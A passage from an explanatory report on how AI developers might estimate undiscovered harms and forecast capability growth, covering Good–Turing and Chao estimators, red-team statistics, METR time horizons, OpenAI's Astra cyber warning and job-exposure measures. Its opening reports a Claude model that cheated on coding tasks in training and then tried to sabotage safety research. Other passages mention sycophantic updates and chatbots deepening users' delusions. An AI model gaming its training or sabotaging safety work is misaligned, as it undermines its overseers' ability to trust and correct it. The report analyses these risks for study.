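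Early stopping helps only if someone is checking for the effect, which has since appeared in more realistic conditions. Evans describes an Anthropic experiment in which a Claude model learned to cheat on coding tasks during training much like the company's own, then tried to sabotage safety research. He also says that Anthropic trained some models for internal testing to answer every request, and that staff used them without realising they had malicious tendencies nobody had intended.

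### Would the search methods have worked?

Four of the search methods can be tried against these cases, although any verdict comes with hindsight.

| Method | Flattering update | Reliance and delusions | Emergent misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers without a script | Yes, some noticed | In part: attachment showed in 2024, but delusions can take months | Only if they asked a code-trained model about other things |
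| Comparison with the previous model | Probably | Poor if both models have the problem | Yes, if the questions went beyond code |
| Replaying old conversations | Probably, as flattery was common | It could reveal bad replies but not their effect on users | Only if someone tried it on the fine-tuned model |
| Asking outside experts | Yes, they had published on it | Yes, at least one psychiatrist | No, most were surprised |

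OpenAI's testers had already noticed the change in the April update, so the company could have avoided the update without a better search. Returning to the March version did not fully solve the problem because, according to The Decoder, that version was sycophantic too.

Asking some psychiatrists an open question would have been the easiest way to notice the delusions. OpenAI has since consulted more than 170 clinicians, but only after the harm had a name.

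Experts would have been little help with emergent misalignment, but a developer could have found it by asking every fine-tuned model a broad set of questions, however narrow the training. Schreiber and Goldstein's test collects three answers to each of 240 prompts, which is trivial work for a large company.

In both cases that reached the public, someone had described the problem beforehand. But we know about these cases because people noticed them, and people notice a harm more easily when they already have a word for it, so the cases don't show that most harms are foreseeable.

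## Can the amount of undiscovered risk be estimated?

A sample of past harms can contain some information about the harms that nobody noticed. Statisticians have found ways to estimate how many species biologists failed to catch when trapping insects in a forest. A developer could apply the same methods to incident reports, or to failures found by red teaming, by treating each type of failure as a species.

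### How likely is the next case to be new?

Good (1953), in *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters*, considered a random sample of n animals from an infinite population. If f₁ species appear in the sample exactly once, the chance that the next animal belongs to a new species is about

f₁ / n

Good gave much of the credit to Alan Turing, the mathematician and wartime codebreaker, and statisticians now call this the Good–Turing estimate.

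Suppose a developer has sorted 200 incidents into 30 kinds. Twelve kinds have occurred once, six twice, and the other twelve account for the remaining 176 incidents. The chance that the next incident is of a new kind is about 12/200, or 6%.

To see why, consider how any one incident compares with the other 199. It looks new only if it is the sole example of its kind, which is true of 12 of the 200. If the incidents arrived in random order, each was equally likely to come last, so there was about a 6% chance that the last one would be new. The chance for the next one should be about the same.

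With so few cases, the estimate is rough. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018), which brought these methods to software testing, cites a proof that the mean squared error is below 1/n, where n is the number of incidents. For 200 incidents, that allows a typical error of up to 7 percentage points, which is more than the estimate itself. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a stricter guarantee that holds for any population. Under that guarantee, a developer would need about 260,000 incidents to be 95% confident that the estimate is within one percentage point. Actual errors are usually smaller than these limits, but with 200 incidents, an estimate of 6% is still not clearly different from one of 4%.

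### At least how many kinds are there?

The statistician Anne Chao published a formula for the total number of kinds in 1984. If S is the number of kinds seen and f₂ the number seen exactly twice, the total is at least about

S + f₁² / (2f₂)

In the invented example, this is 30 + 144/12 = 42, so the developer has probably missed at least 12 kinds. Together, the missing kinds would account for only about 6% of incidents.

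This calculation relies on the rare kinds. A kind that occurred 40 times was never likely to escape notice, so its count doesn't help estimate how many kinds were missed. If many kinds have turned up once and few have turned up twice, the sample has probably missed other rare kinds.

*Thirty years of progeny from Chao's inequality* (Chao and Colwell, 2017) explains the short proof. In a simplified version, let λ be the average number of times a particular kind would appear in a sample of this size. The chances that it appears zero times, once or twice are e^(−λ), λe^(−λ) and λ²e^(−λ)/2. Adding these up over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds that appear zero times (f₀), once (f₁) and twice (f₂). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, f₁² is at most f₀ × 2f₂, so f₀ is at least f₁²/(2f₂). The two are equal if every kind is equally common. Otherwise the formula underestimates the total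 number of kinds.

The formula gives a lower bound, but no matching formula gives an upper bound. Mao and Lindsay (2007), in *Estimating the Number of Classes*, proved that a confidence interval for the number of kinds has to be one-sided. Suppose a million further kinds of incident exist, each with a one-in-a-trillion chance of being the next to occur. The developer's 200 incidents would almost certainly look the same with or without them. Good also warned that there could nearly always be "a very large number of extremely rare species".

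The lower bound can also be far too low. Mao and Lindsay analysed a genetic sample in which researchers had found 1,825 genes. Chao's formula gives a lower bound of about 5,900 for the total, but a more elaborate lower bound calculated from the same data is 7,392.

### What does a clean record show?

Even if an event has not yet happened, an upper limit on its probability can be estimated. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues reminded surgeons who claimed no deaths in their series of keyhole operations of the rule of three. If something has not happened in n independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. A surgeon with no deaths in 100 operations can therefore rule out a death rate much above 3%, but not one of 2%.

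The rule follows from the chance of seeing no failures in n trials, which is (1 − p)ⁿ if each trial fails with probability p. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives almost exactly 3/n when n is large.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the rule to safety tests. If a model gives no harmful answers to 520 test prompts, its rate of harmful answers to similar prompts could still be as high as one in 174. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would pass this test 59% of the time. Such tests are still useful for detecting more common harms. Keeping the chance of a false pass below 5% takes 299 prompts for a harm that occurs once in 100 prompts, and almost 30,000 for one that occurs once in 10,000.

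Those figures are for independent trials, and test prompts often aren't independent. Developers may write 25 versions of one template, and a model that refuses the first will probably refuse the rest. With a modest correlation of 0.1 within each group of 25, Kaur calculates that 520 prompts are worth only about 150 independent ones. An expert who tries 100 prompts, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. A test with no failures puts no limit on failures in real use unless the test prompts resemble what users will ask. Kaur compared two popular test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries.

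The rule also covers only failures that the person or program marking the answers would recognise. If the marker checks only for weapons advice, all 520 answers could pass and still encourage a delusion.

### How software testers use these estimates

Software testers have the most practical experience with estimating how many kinds remain unseen. A fuzzer is a program that feeds huge numbers of random inputs to another program to try to make it crash. Böhme compared this to trapping insects, with each input as an individual insect and the path it takes through the program's code as its species.

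In one test, a fuzzer ran for a week on a program that reads image files. After 12 hours it had tried 63.6 million inputs and found 4,944 paths, 447 of them only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next input would reveal a new path was therefore about seven in a million, or a new path roughly every minute and a half. After 24 hours only 95 paths had been reached just once, and the expected wait had grown to 15 minutes. A tester could reasonably have stopped there, since six more days raised the estimated share of paths found only from about 98% to 99.7%.

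No input crashed the program, so any path that leads to a crash was still undiscovered. The chance of finding a new path was therefore an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause a crash. This result is useful because it puts a number on a danger nobody has seen, but it applies only to inputs that the fuzzer can produce and errors that its crash detector can recognise.

The same experiment shows how the estimates can go wrong. The 12-hour figures imply a total of about 6,370 paths, but by the end of the week the estimate had dropped to 5,408. This is probably because the formulas require the chance of finding each path to stay the same, while this fuzzer shifts towards inputs similar to those that found something new. In a related test, Böhme predicted from the first 10 minutes that the fuzzer would have reached 71.7% of the program's statements after 15 minutes, but it reached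 83.3%. He found that such errors shrink as a run gets longer, but a company that has collected a few hundred incidents is still at an early stage of gathering data.

### Counting what language models know

Researchers have also applied the Good–Turing estimate to language models, though mainly to measure knowledge. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked models 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems. They checked the answers against Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites, counted how often each theorem appeared, and used a smoothed version of the estimate to predict how many more would appear in 100 times as many answers. GPT-4o named fewer theorems than the older GPT-3.5 (702 compared with 868) but had a higher estimated total (1,189 compared with 1,064).

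Those totals depend heavily on what counts as a theorem. Including lemmas, laws, formulas and similar items raised the number that GPT-4o had named by 39%, to 974, and doubled its estimated total to 2,410. Mathematicians have reference works that settle whether two names belong to the same theorem, but no reference work on AI harms includes the undiscovered ones.

*Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) notes that researchers have seldom connected estimates of unseen events with the risk of deploying a machine-learning system. It proposes a measure that counts both situations the system has never encountered and those it has encountered too few times to handle reliably. Including the second group is sensible because seeing a kind of failure once rarely teaches a developer how to prevent it.

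### Forecasting a rare behaviour that has a name

Developers can make more detailed forecasts once they know which behaviour they are looking for. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used small tests to predict how a model would respond to a much larger number of questions. Their method relies on the fact that a model's answers vary. It might refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once, so a question that has never produced a harmful answer can still have a measurable chance of producing one. They call this chance p the question's elicitation probability, and use it as follows:

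1. They estimate p for each question in a small test set.
2. They convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and keep the ten highest.
3. They fit a straight line relating these scores to the logarithm of how rare such a high score is.
4. They extend the line to the number of questions expected after release.

In an invented example, the most dangerous question in 100 gets a harmful answer 0.1% of the time, and the most dangerous in 1,000 does so 1% of the time. The line predicts about 4.6% for the most dangerous question in 10,000 and 13% for the most dangerous in 100,000.

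The researchers tried this with questions about 19 hazardous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000. Of these forecasts, 72% were within a factor of ten of the true value, rising to 86% for forecasts from 900 questions to 90,000. But the average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 on a logarithmic scale), so some forecasts must have missed by factors of thousands. A simpler statistical method had an average error of about 250-fold and underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the new method.

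In most of these errors, the forecast and actual probabilities were both tiny, so the errors matter less than they might seem to. But tiny probabilities add up over many questions, so the researchers also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer among as many as 500,000 questions. Their forecasts from 1,000 questions were off by an average factor of about 20.

Chatbots receive billions of questions, far more than Jones and colleagues could check. They think the line would extend that far but did not test it. They also drew their test questions and simulated deployment from the same source. Real users may ask different things, or change their questions when the first attempt fails. A better formula cannot correct for differences between tests and real use. Such differences also made OpenAI's forecast of calculator hacking less accurate.

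Above all, the researchers had to specify the harmful answer before they could measure its probability. A developer can use their method to estimate that one user in a million will get instructions for a poison. OpenAI could not have used it to anticipate delusions in 2023 unless somebody had suggested checking for them. Good–Turing and Chao's formula need no description in advance, because people can sort the cases after they occur. But the developer learns only how often something new is likely to appear and roughly how many kinds have not yet been seen, not what they are.

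### What the estimates leave out

The estimate is only reliable if the forest stays the same while the biologist samples it. A new AI model can break this condition overnight. For example, an estimate based on typed conversations would not have covered GPT-4o's voice imitation. Incident databases also depend on what journalists report, so a 6% estimate from one would be the chance that the next *reported* incident is of a new kind. The chance that the next harm is of a new kind could be very different.

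The estimates also leave out severity. A chatbot that names every hero Elias Thorne and one that helps to start an epidemic would each count as one kind of incident. If the worst harms are also among the rarest, a low estimate gives little reassurance about them. Even if the chance that the next incident is of a new kind were only 0.1%, one of the missing kinds could kill thousands of people.

Finally, these estimates depend on people recognising a new kind of incident as new. If they file it under a familiar heading, the list looks more complete than it is. Suppose that a hurried editor in the invented example does this with six of the 12 one-off incidents. The developer now has 24 kinds, six of them seen once and six seen twice. The estimated chance that the next incident is new falls from 6% to 3%, and the estimated minimum number of kinds falls from 42 to 27, although the actual risk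 has not changed.

Errors can also add false singletons (species seen only once). Biologists who identify microbes from their DNA, for example, can mistake a misread sequence for a new species. *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* therefore proposes estimating the true number of singletons instead of relying on the raw count. That correction would not help the hurried editor's employer much, because the mistakes in that case remove singletons.

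A developer could at least measure how much its estimate depends on labelling by having two people sort the same 200 incidents separately and each calculate f₁/n from their own labels. If one gets 6% and the other 3%, they should review the incidents they classified differently, since these may include a new kind of harm.

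## How much warning do capability trends give?

Counting past incidents can suggest how many kinds of harm a developer has missed, but not when the next one will appear. To predict dates, forecasters usually plot each new AI model's measured capability against its release date and extend the trend line. The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and has been regular enough for rough forecasts of when models will manage longer tasks. Even so, in August 2026 OpenAI had only a few days' notice that a model might have crossed the company's most serious threshold for hacking.

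### How METR draws its line

METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The length is the time a skilled person needs, however long the model takes. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*:

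1. METR hires specialists to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours. For tasks without reliable times, METR mostly relies on experts' estimates.
2. A model attempts each task about six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the length of the task.
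4. The length at which this curve passes through 50% is the model's 50% time horizon.
5. METR plots the horizons of successive models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend, which gives the doubling time.

The curve, slightly rearranged, is

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model should succeed on 50% of attempts at two-hour tasks, 20% at eight-hour tasks and 80% at half-hour tasks.

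A 50% success rate can hide large differences between tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are new to each task, so an employee who knows the project would often be faster.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the collection to 228 tasks and reported that horizons had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. Another METR update that November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal's *AI Can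 Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons now double roughly every 3.6 months.

### How uncertain is the line?

METR's estimates are least certain for the newest models, which matter most for a warning. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every 131 days, they take almost 16 months to grow from the low end of that interval to the high end.

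The main problem was a shortage of hard tasks. None was longer than 30 hours, and METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more. A few tasks could therefore change an estimate substantially. When METR (2026) left out publicly available tasks, its estimate for Opus 4.6 fell from 12 hours to about seven, mostly because the model had done very well on a handful of public research tasks. The estimate would also have fallen, to nine hours, if Opus 4.6 had never failed a task shorter than 15 minutes, because those few failures flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% success at a longer task length. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

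The doubling time is less sensitive to errors in human task times than the horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people, including attempts in which people had failed, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3, but if it affected every task equally, the doubling time would stay the same. Such an error would still move the date of a particular milestone by about five months.

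A forecaster also has to decide how much past data to use. Suppose a model has a horizon of 12 hours today, and the forecaster wants to know when models will reach 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. If horizons keep doubling at the rate measured since 2024, that would take 11 months. At the rate since 2023 it would take 16 months, and at the rate since 2019, two years. All three rates come from the same METR release.

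Even a perfectly measured horizon can be misleading, because a tenfold increase is harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people need. Difficulty hardly rose between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, so going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. A slight improvement in a model could look like a large one between 2 and 30 minutes, and nobody knows whether difficulty also levels off among tasks that take weeks.

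METR's original tasks also have clear instructions and answers that a program can mark, so they are tidier than most work. In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. METR still rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

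In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates of models' time horizons with OpenAI and Google data on real work inside the two companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, a ten-hour horizon on benchmarks would correspond to about 18 minutes of real work. Part of this gap may come from the 80% requirement. If a quarter of the jobs that employees give a model are impossible or badly described, no model can succeed at 80% of them, however short they are. But this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, and forecasts that extend METR's trend line to research in general will probably be too early.

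### Joining many tests into one scale

Most benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions) are useful for only a few years. On MMLU, a general-knowledge test from 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, no model can legitimately score much above 93%, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. A trend line through MMLU scores would have flattened while models kept improving.

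In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), Ho and colleagues joined many benchmarks into a single scale with a formula from educational testing:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a sets how quickly scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer searches for the values that best match all the known scores. Suppose an old model and a middling one have both taken an easy test, and the middling one and a new one have both taken a hard test. The middling model's scores link the two tests, which puts the old and new models on the same scale even though they never took the same test.

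The research group Epoch AI estimates with this method that the best models improve by about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The units have no meaning outside the scale, so they are harder to picture than hours of a programmer's time. But the scale can draw on far more tests than METR's. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of explanatory notes, records that Anthropic used a version of it to assess its Claude Mythos Preview model.

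Progress on combined scales can also change speed. Epoch AI found that its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster that October. Both changes roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and with companies' heavier use of reinforcement learning. Someone who extended the trend at the start of 2024 would have expected the models of 2026 to be much weaker than they are.

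The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 separately tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, the skills a model would need to copy itself, how long experts take to get around a model's safeguards, and emotional reliance on chatbots. The institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling about every eight months. A developer worried about hacking would find that trend more useful than an average across all abilities.

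### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

If each month's newest model mastered one more task on a 100-task benchmark, going from complete failure to complete success, the average score would rise steadily by one point a month. Yet each ability would appear suddenly, and you couldn't tell from the trend which would come next.

Success on individual tasks can jump even when the overall trend is fairly smooth, as it did between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. METR listed six public tasks on which the older model had not always succeeded. Success rose from 0% to 83% on a task about finding a formula that fits some data, and from 0% to 100% on one about training a small language model to chat. Another task stayed at 0%. These results don't show how common such jumps are, because they come from a few attempts at a few tasks that METR chose because they had changed the estimate.

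In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, described "emergent abilities" that were absent in small models and present in large ones, such as answering certain arithmetic problems. They argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. The following year, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University replied that many of the jumps came from how researchers had scored the answers. If only a completely correct answer counts, a model that gets most of the digits right scores zero. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit, the improvement was much less sudden.

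The reply is right about measurement, but less reassuring about danger. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps, all of which have to work. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes the whole attack 12% of the time. At 95% a step, that rises to 36%, and at 99%, to 82%. As the model gradually improves at each step, its success rate on the whole attack rises sharply, and that rate is what matters to an attacker. A developer who measures the separate steps can anticipate this, but only if they have already thought of the attack.

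Some measures are smooth because they leave out the training that produces many of the new abilities. One is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model that typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed that AI companies set shared limits based partly on perplexity, and pass each limit only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough.

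In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), replied with the company's own figures and argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Developers measure it before the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to write code and solve scientific problems. Two models with the same perplexity could therefore differ greatly in their ability to break into a network. Kaplan added that a limit on perplexity would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Developers can still use perplexity to forecast how strong a model will be at the end of its first stage of training, but it would give poor warning of dangerous skills the model learns later.

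### How much notice did OpenAI have of Astra?

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a broad goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), the company wrote that it had reached this conclusion "last night", based on evaluations "over the past few days" and expert assessments.

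OpenAI had known what to look for since December 2023 and had rated earlier models one level lower, but it had only a few days' notice that a model would reach the higher level. In its 2023 framework, it had promised to forecast how risks would develop, to gain lead time for safety and security measures. The framework didn't specify how much lead time, but most people would consider a few days too short. METR needs at least one to two weeks just to run its standard evaluation on a new model.

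OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. It isolated test environments, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of the files that contain it. Automated monitors now read the model's written reasoning whenever it acts as an agent, including during training, and can set off a security review. OpenAI also planned tests with government agencies and safety organisations. (Astra had no part in the security incident that OpenAI was dealing with at the time.)

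The pause implies that some people had been using Astra under controls too weak for a Critical model, so the warning came late. But OpenAI acted before it was sure. It had done better in June 2025, when it described its preparations for the High threshold in biology while its models were still approaching that level. OpenAI could act quickly in both cases because the thresholds already existed.

Outsiders had less information. METR publishes horizons only for models that are already public, so a company's unreleased models can be much more capable than the newest model on the graph.

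Anthropic faced a vaguer threshold that autumn, which its Responsible Scaling Policy sets for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Anthropic meets it when capabilities advance twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, read a METR investigation of the company as evidence that it already had. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the investigation. METR's best estimate was that progress was about twice as fast as the historical rate, but it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. With a range that wide, people can disagree about whether a company has already crossed a threshold, and the company might get no clear warning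 before it does.

### How have forecasts of AI progress done?

Early forecasts were often far too cautious. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts for MATH, a test of competition mathematics problems. The forecasters expected the best AI score in June 2022 to be about 13%, but it was 50%. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in a tournament whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent forecasting records on other subjects, gave this a 2.3% chance, and specialists gave it 8.6%. Models from two companies reached that standard in July 2025.

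Some forecasters then overcorrected. In *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from the AI Futures Project, the best score on a programming benchmark reaches 85% by the end of August 2025. That month, a commenter on LessWrong pointed out that the actual best score was 75% (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Another commenter noted that the scenario's fastest line put the 80% time horizon at four hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6, released a few weeks after that deadline, had an 80% horizon of little more than one hour. Greenblatt (2025) recalls in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* having found the arguments for very fast progress reasonably compelling, and having thought such progress might mean a 50% horizon of eight hours by August, but GPT-5's was a little over two hours.

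In January 2026, Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th to 80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. By March she thought this forecast was much too low. Early in the year, traders on the Manifold prediction market *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* put the chance of a horizon above 40 hours at 14%. If GPT-6 Astra's horizon is about a working week, the outcome was near the top of Cotra's range and close to one the traders considered unlikely. METR changed its tasks in November, so the comparison is not quite fair to either forecast.

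AI progress is now ahead of the AI Futures Project's scenario, *AI 2027*, by at least one of the group's measures. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's investigation of Anthropic to calculate that AI was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had supposed it would five months later. In August, the most bullish of them had given a 50% chance that AI would be able to replace a company's human researchers before 2029. In November, in response to the new estimate, all of them thought this was likely to happen in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. Such a large revision after one uncertain estimate calls for caution about the new date, though refusing to revise would have been no better.

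The cases above cannot give an average accuracy, because these forecasters erred in both directions and people tend to discuss the most striking errors. They do suggest that a year-ahead forecast of the time horizon can easily be wrong by a factor of two or three, or several months of progress. Companies can also ask AI models to make such forecasts. A model's good record on elections or share prices would be weak evidence that it can predict AI progress, since superforecasters had such records and still made these errors. Like any outsider's forecasts, the model's could not draw on information about an unreleased model such as Astra unless a developer shared it.

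### What nobody has plotted

A trend can help a developer estimate when a named ability may arrive, because someone has already chosen that ability and written tests for it. METR can estimate when models will finish month-long programming tasks because it has a set of programming tasks and knows roughly how long they take people. In 2023 nobody had a graph of how often chatbots deepened their users' delusions, and even a perfect forecast of METR's trend or Epoch's index would not have prompted anyone to make one.

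Trends could still help a developer decide when to search. The developer could start a new round of open-ended red teaming whenever a model's time horizon has doubled since the last round or a model scores well above the trend on a combined scale. New abilities are more likely to have appeared by then, though testers would still have to work out which could hurt anyone.

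## How is a forecast of AI capability turned into a forecast of jobs?

Forecasters turn a forecast of AI capability into a forecast of jobs in steps, and they have to make an assumption at each one. Even someone who knew exactly when AI models will finish month-long programming tasks would need these assumptions to estimate how many programmers would then have jobs.

| Step | What the forecaster estimates | A common assumption |
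|---|---|---|
| Ability | What models can do, and when | Models do as well at work as they do on tests |
| Tasks exposed | The share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up | A list of tasks describes the job well |
| Adoption | How much of that work employers give to AI | Employers use AI wherever it is cheaper |
| Output per worker | How much more each person produces | Checking the AI's work takes little time |
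| Demand | How much more customers buy | Savings reach customers as lower prices |
| Employment | How many people have work afterwards | Workers who lose jobs find others |

Small errors in the early steps multiply. If, for example, bookkeepers spend 75% of their hours on exposed tasks, employers give 80% of that work to AI, and AI halves the time it takes, the labour needed for a set of accounts falls by 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 30%. If each of those three figures were a fifth lower, it would fall by only 15%.

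Some AI developers employ economists to study these steps. Anthropic's economics team monitors how AI affects people, firms and economies so that policymakers can prepare, according to the team's page, *Economics*. OpenAI also has economists, and its researchers built GDPval, a test of professional work. These teams work outside the safety frameworks, which don't require either company to hold back a model because of job losses. Anthropic has proposed tiers of US public policy for increasing disruption to jobs. The tiers look a little like capability thresholds, but they don't limit what Anthropic releases.

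### Scoring tasks from a list

Most exposure scores derive from *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI and elsewhere. The paper used a US government database of the tasks in about 1,000 occupations. Human reviewers and GPT-4 both labelled tasks as exposed if a language model, alone or with software built around it, could at least halve the time a person needs without making the result worse. About 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least half exposed.

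Newspapers often reported such figures as jobs at risk. But if half of a job's equally long tasks are exposed, and AI halves the time each of those takes, the worker saves only a quarter of the week.

The effect on jobs also depends on which tasks AI takes over. Neil Thompson, an MIT researcher who has worked on this with the economist David Autor, gave two examples on a Goldman Sachs podcast. Satellite navigation took over the most expert part of taxi driving, knowing the streets. Many more people could then drive for a living, and wages fell. Spell checkers took over the least expert part of proofreading. Fewer people could do the remaining work, such as improving the structure of an argument, and they earned more. The two trades might still have the same exposure score.

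### Watching what people use AI for

Anthropic's Economic Index measures what people use AI for, rather than what AI could do. Software much like Clio sorts conversations with Claude and matches them to tasks from the occupational list. An occupation's observed exposure is the share of its tasks that already appear in the data.

Anthropic has changed the method several times in 2026. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) added measures of the skills involved, the task's complexity, Claude's autonomy, Claude's success and whether the purpose was work, study or personal use. Claude produces these measures by answering set questions about anonymised transcripts. In its March report, Anthropic (2026) still relied on one week of conversations. For the June report, Anthropic (2026) sampled conversations continuously and classified what each one produced, such as a document or a piece of code.

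The June results show how much the product affects the way people work. People writing a blog post in Anthropic's chat product or in Cowork, its tool for office work, typically went back and forth with Claude 13 times. In Claude Code, which is mainly for programmers, people typically produced a blog post with a single prompt. A forecaster who measured only chats would conclude that people stay closely involved in the writing.

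Anthropic also surveyed users and linked about 9,700 of their responses to their usage. Respondents said AI could do a larger share of their tasks than observed exposure suggests, but a smaller share than theoretical scores like those Eloundou and colleagues devised. More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their tasks within a year. Programmers and construction managers expected about the same amount of progress from very different starting levels. About 10% thought they were likely to lose their own job in the next year, and they worried more about junior colleagues.

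The respondents are not typical workers. Computer and mathematical occupations made up about 30% of the sample, compared with 4% of US employment, and only 12% of respondents were women. The Index also assigns each conversation to the occupation that usually does the task, which may not be the user's. Managers were 23% of respondents, but management tasks made up only 4% of sessions. A manager who has Claude write a program therefore raises the observed exposure of programmers. That could be an early sign that the manager will hire fewer programmers, or the manager may never have intended to hire any.

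### Why two tests of real work disagree

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both test models on work that people have been paid to do. In autumn 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 matched or beat professionals' work on roughly 40% of GDPval tasks, but it completed fewer than 2% of Remote Labor Index projects to an acceptable standard.

In September 2025, OpenAI released GDPval, a set of 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The tasks include producing legal briefs, engineering designs and nursing care plans. A model receives the instructions and any files, then produces a finished piece of work. Other professionals compare it with a human expert's version without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at first, winning or tying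 almost half the time. By December, OpenAI was reporting that GPT-5.2 won or tied about 71% of the time.

Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released the Remote Labor Index that October. It consists of 240 freelance projects, each with the original brief, the files and the freelancer's finished work. Many involve video, animation, architecture, product design or audio. Evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best system at the time, an agent called Manus, met this standard on 2.5% of the projects.

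Part of the gap comes from length. A GDPval task takes an expert about seven hours on average, and a Remote Labor Index project took about 29, roughly four times as long. If a project had four parts and a model did each part well enough 40% of the time, it would get all four right only 2.6% of the time. That happens to be close to the real scores. Length can't be the whole explanation, though, because half of the projects took the freelancer less than 12 hours.

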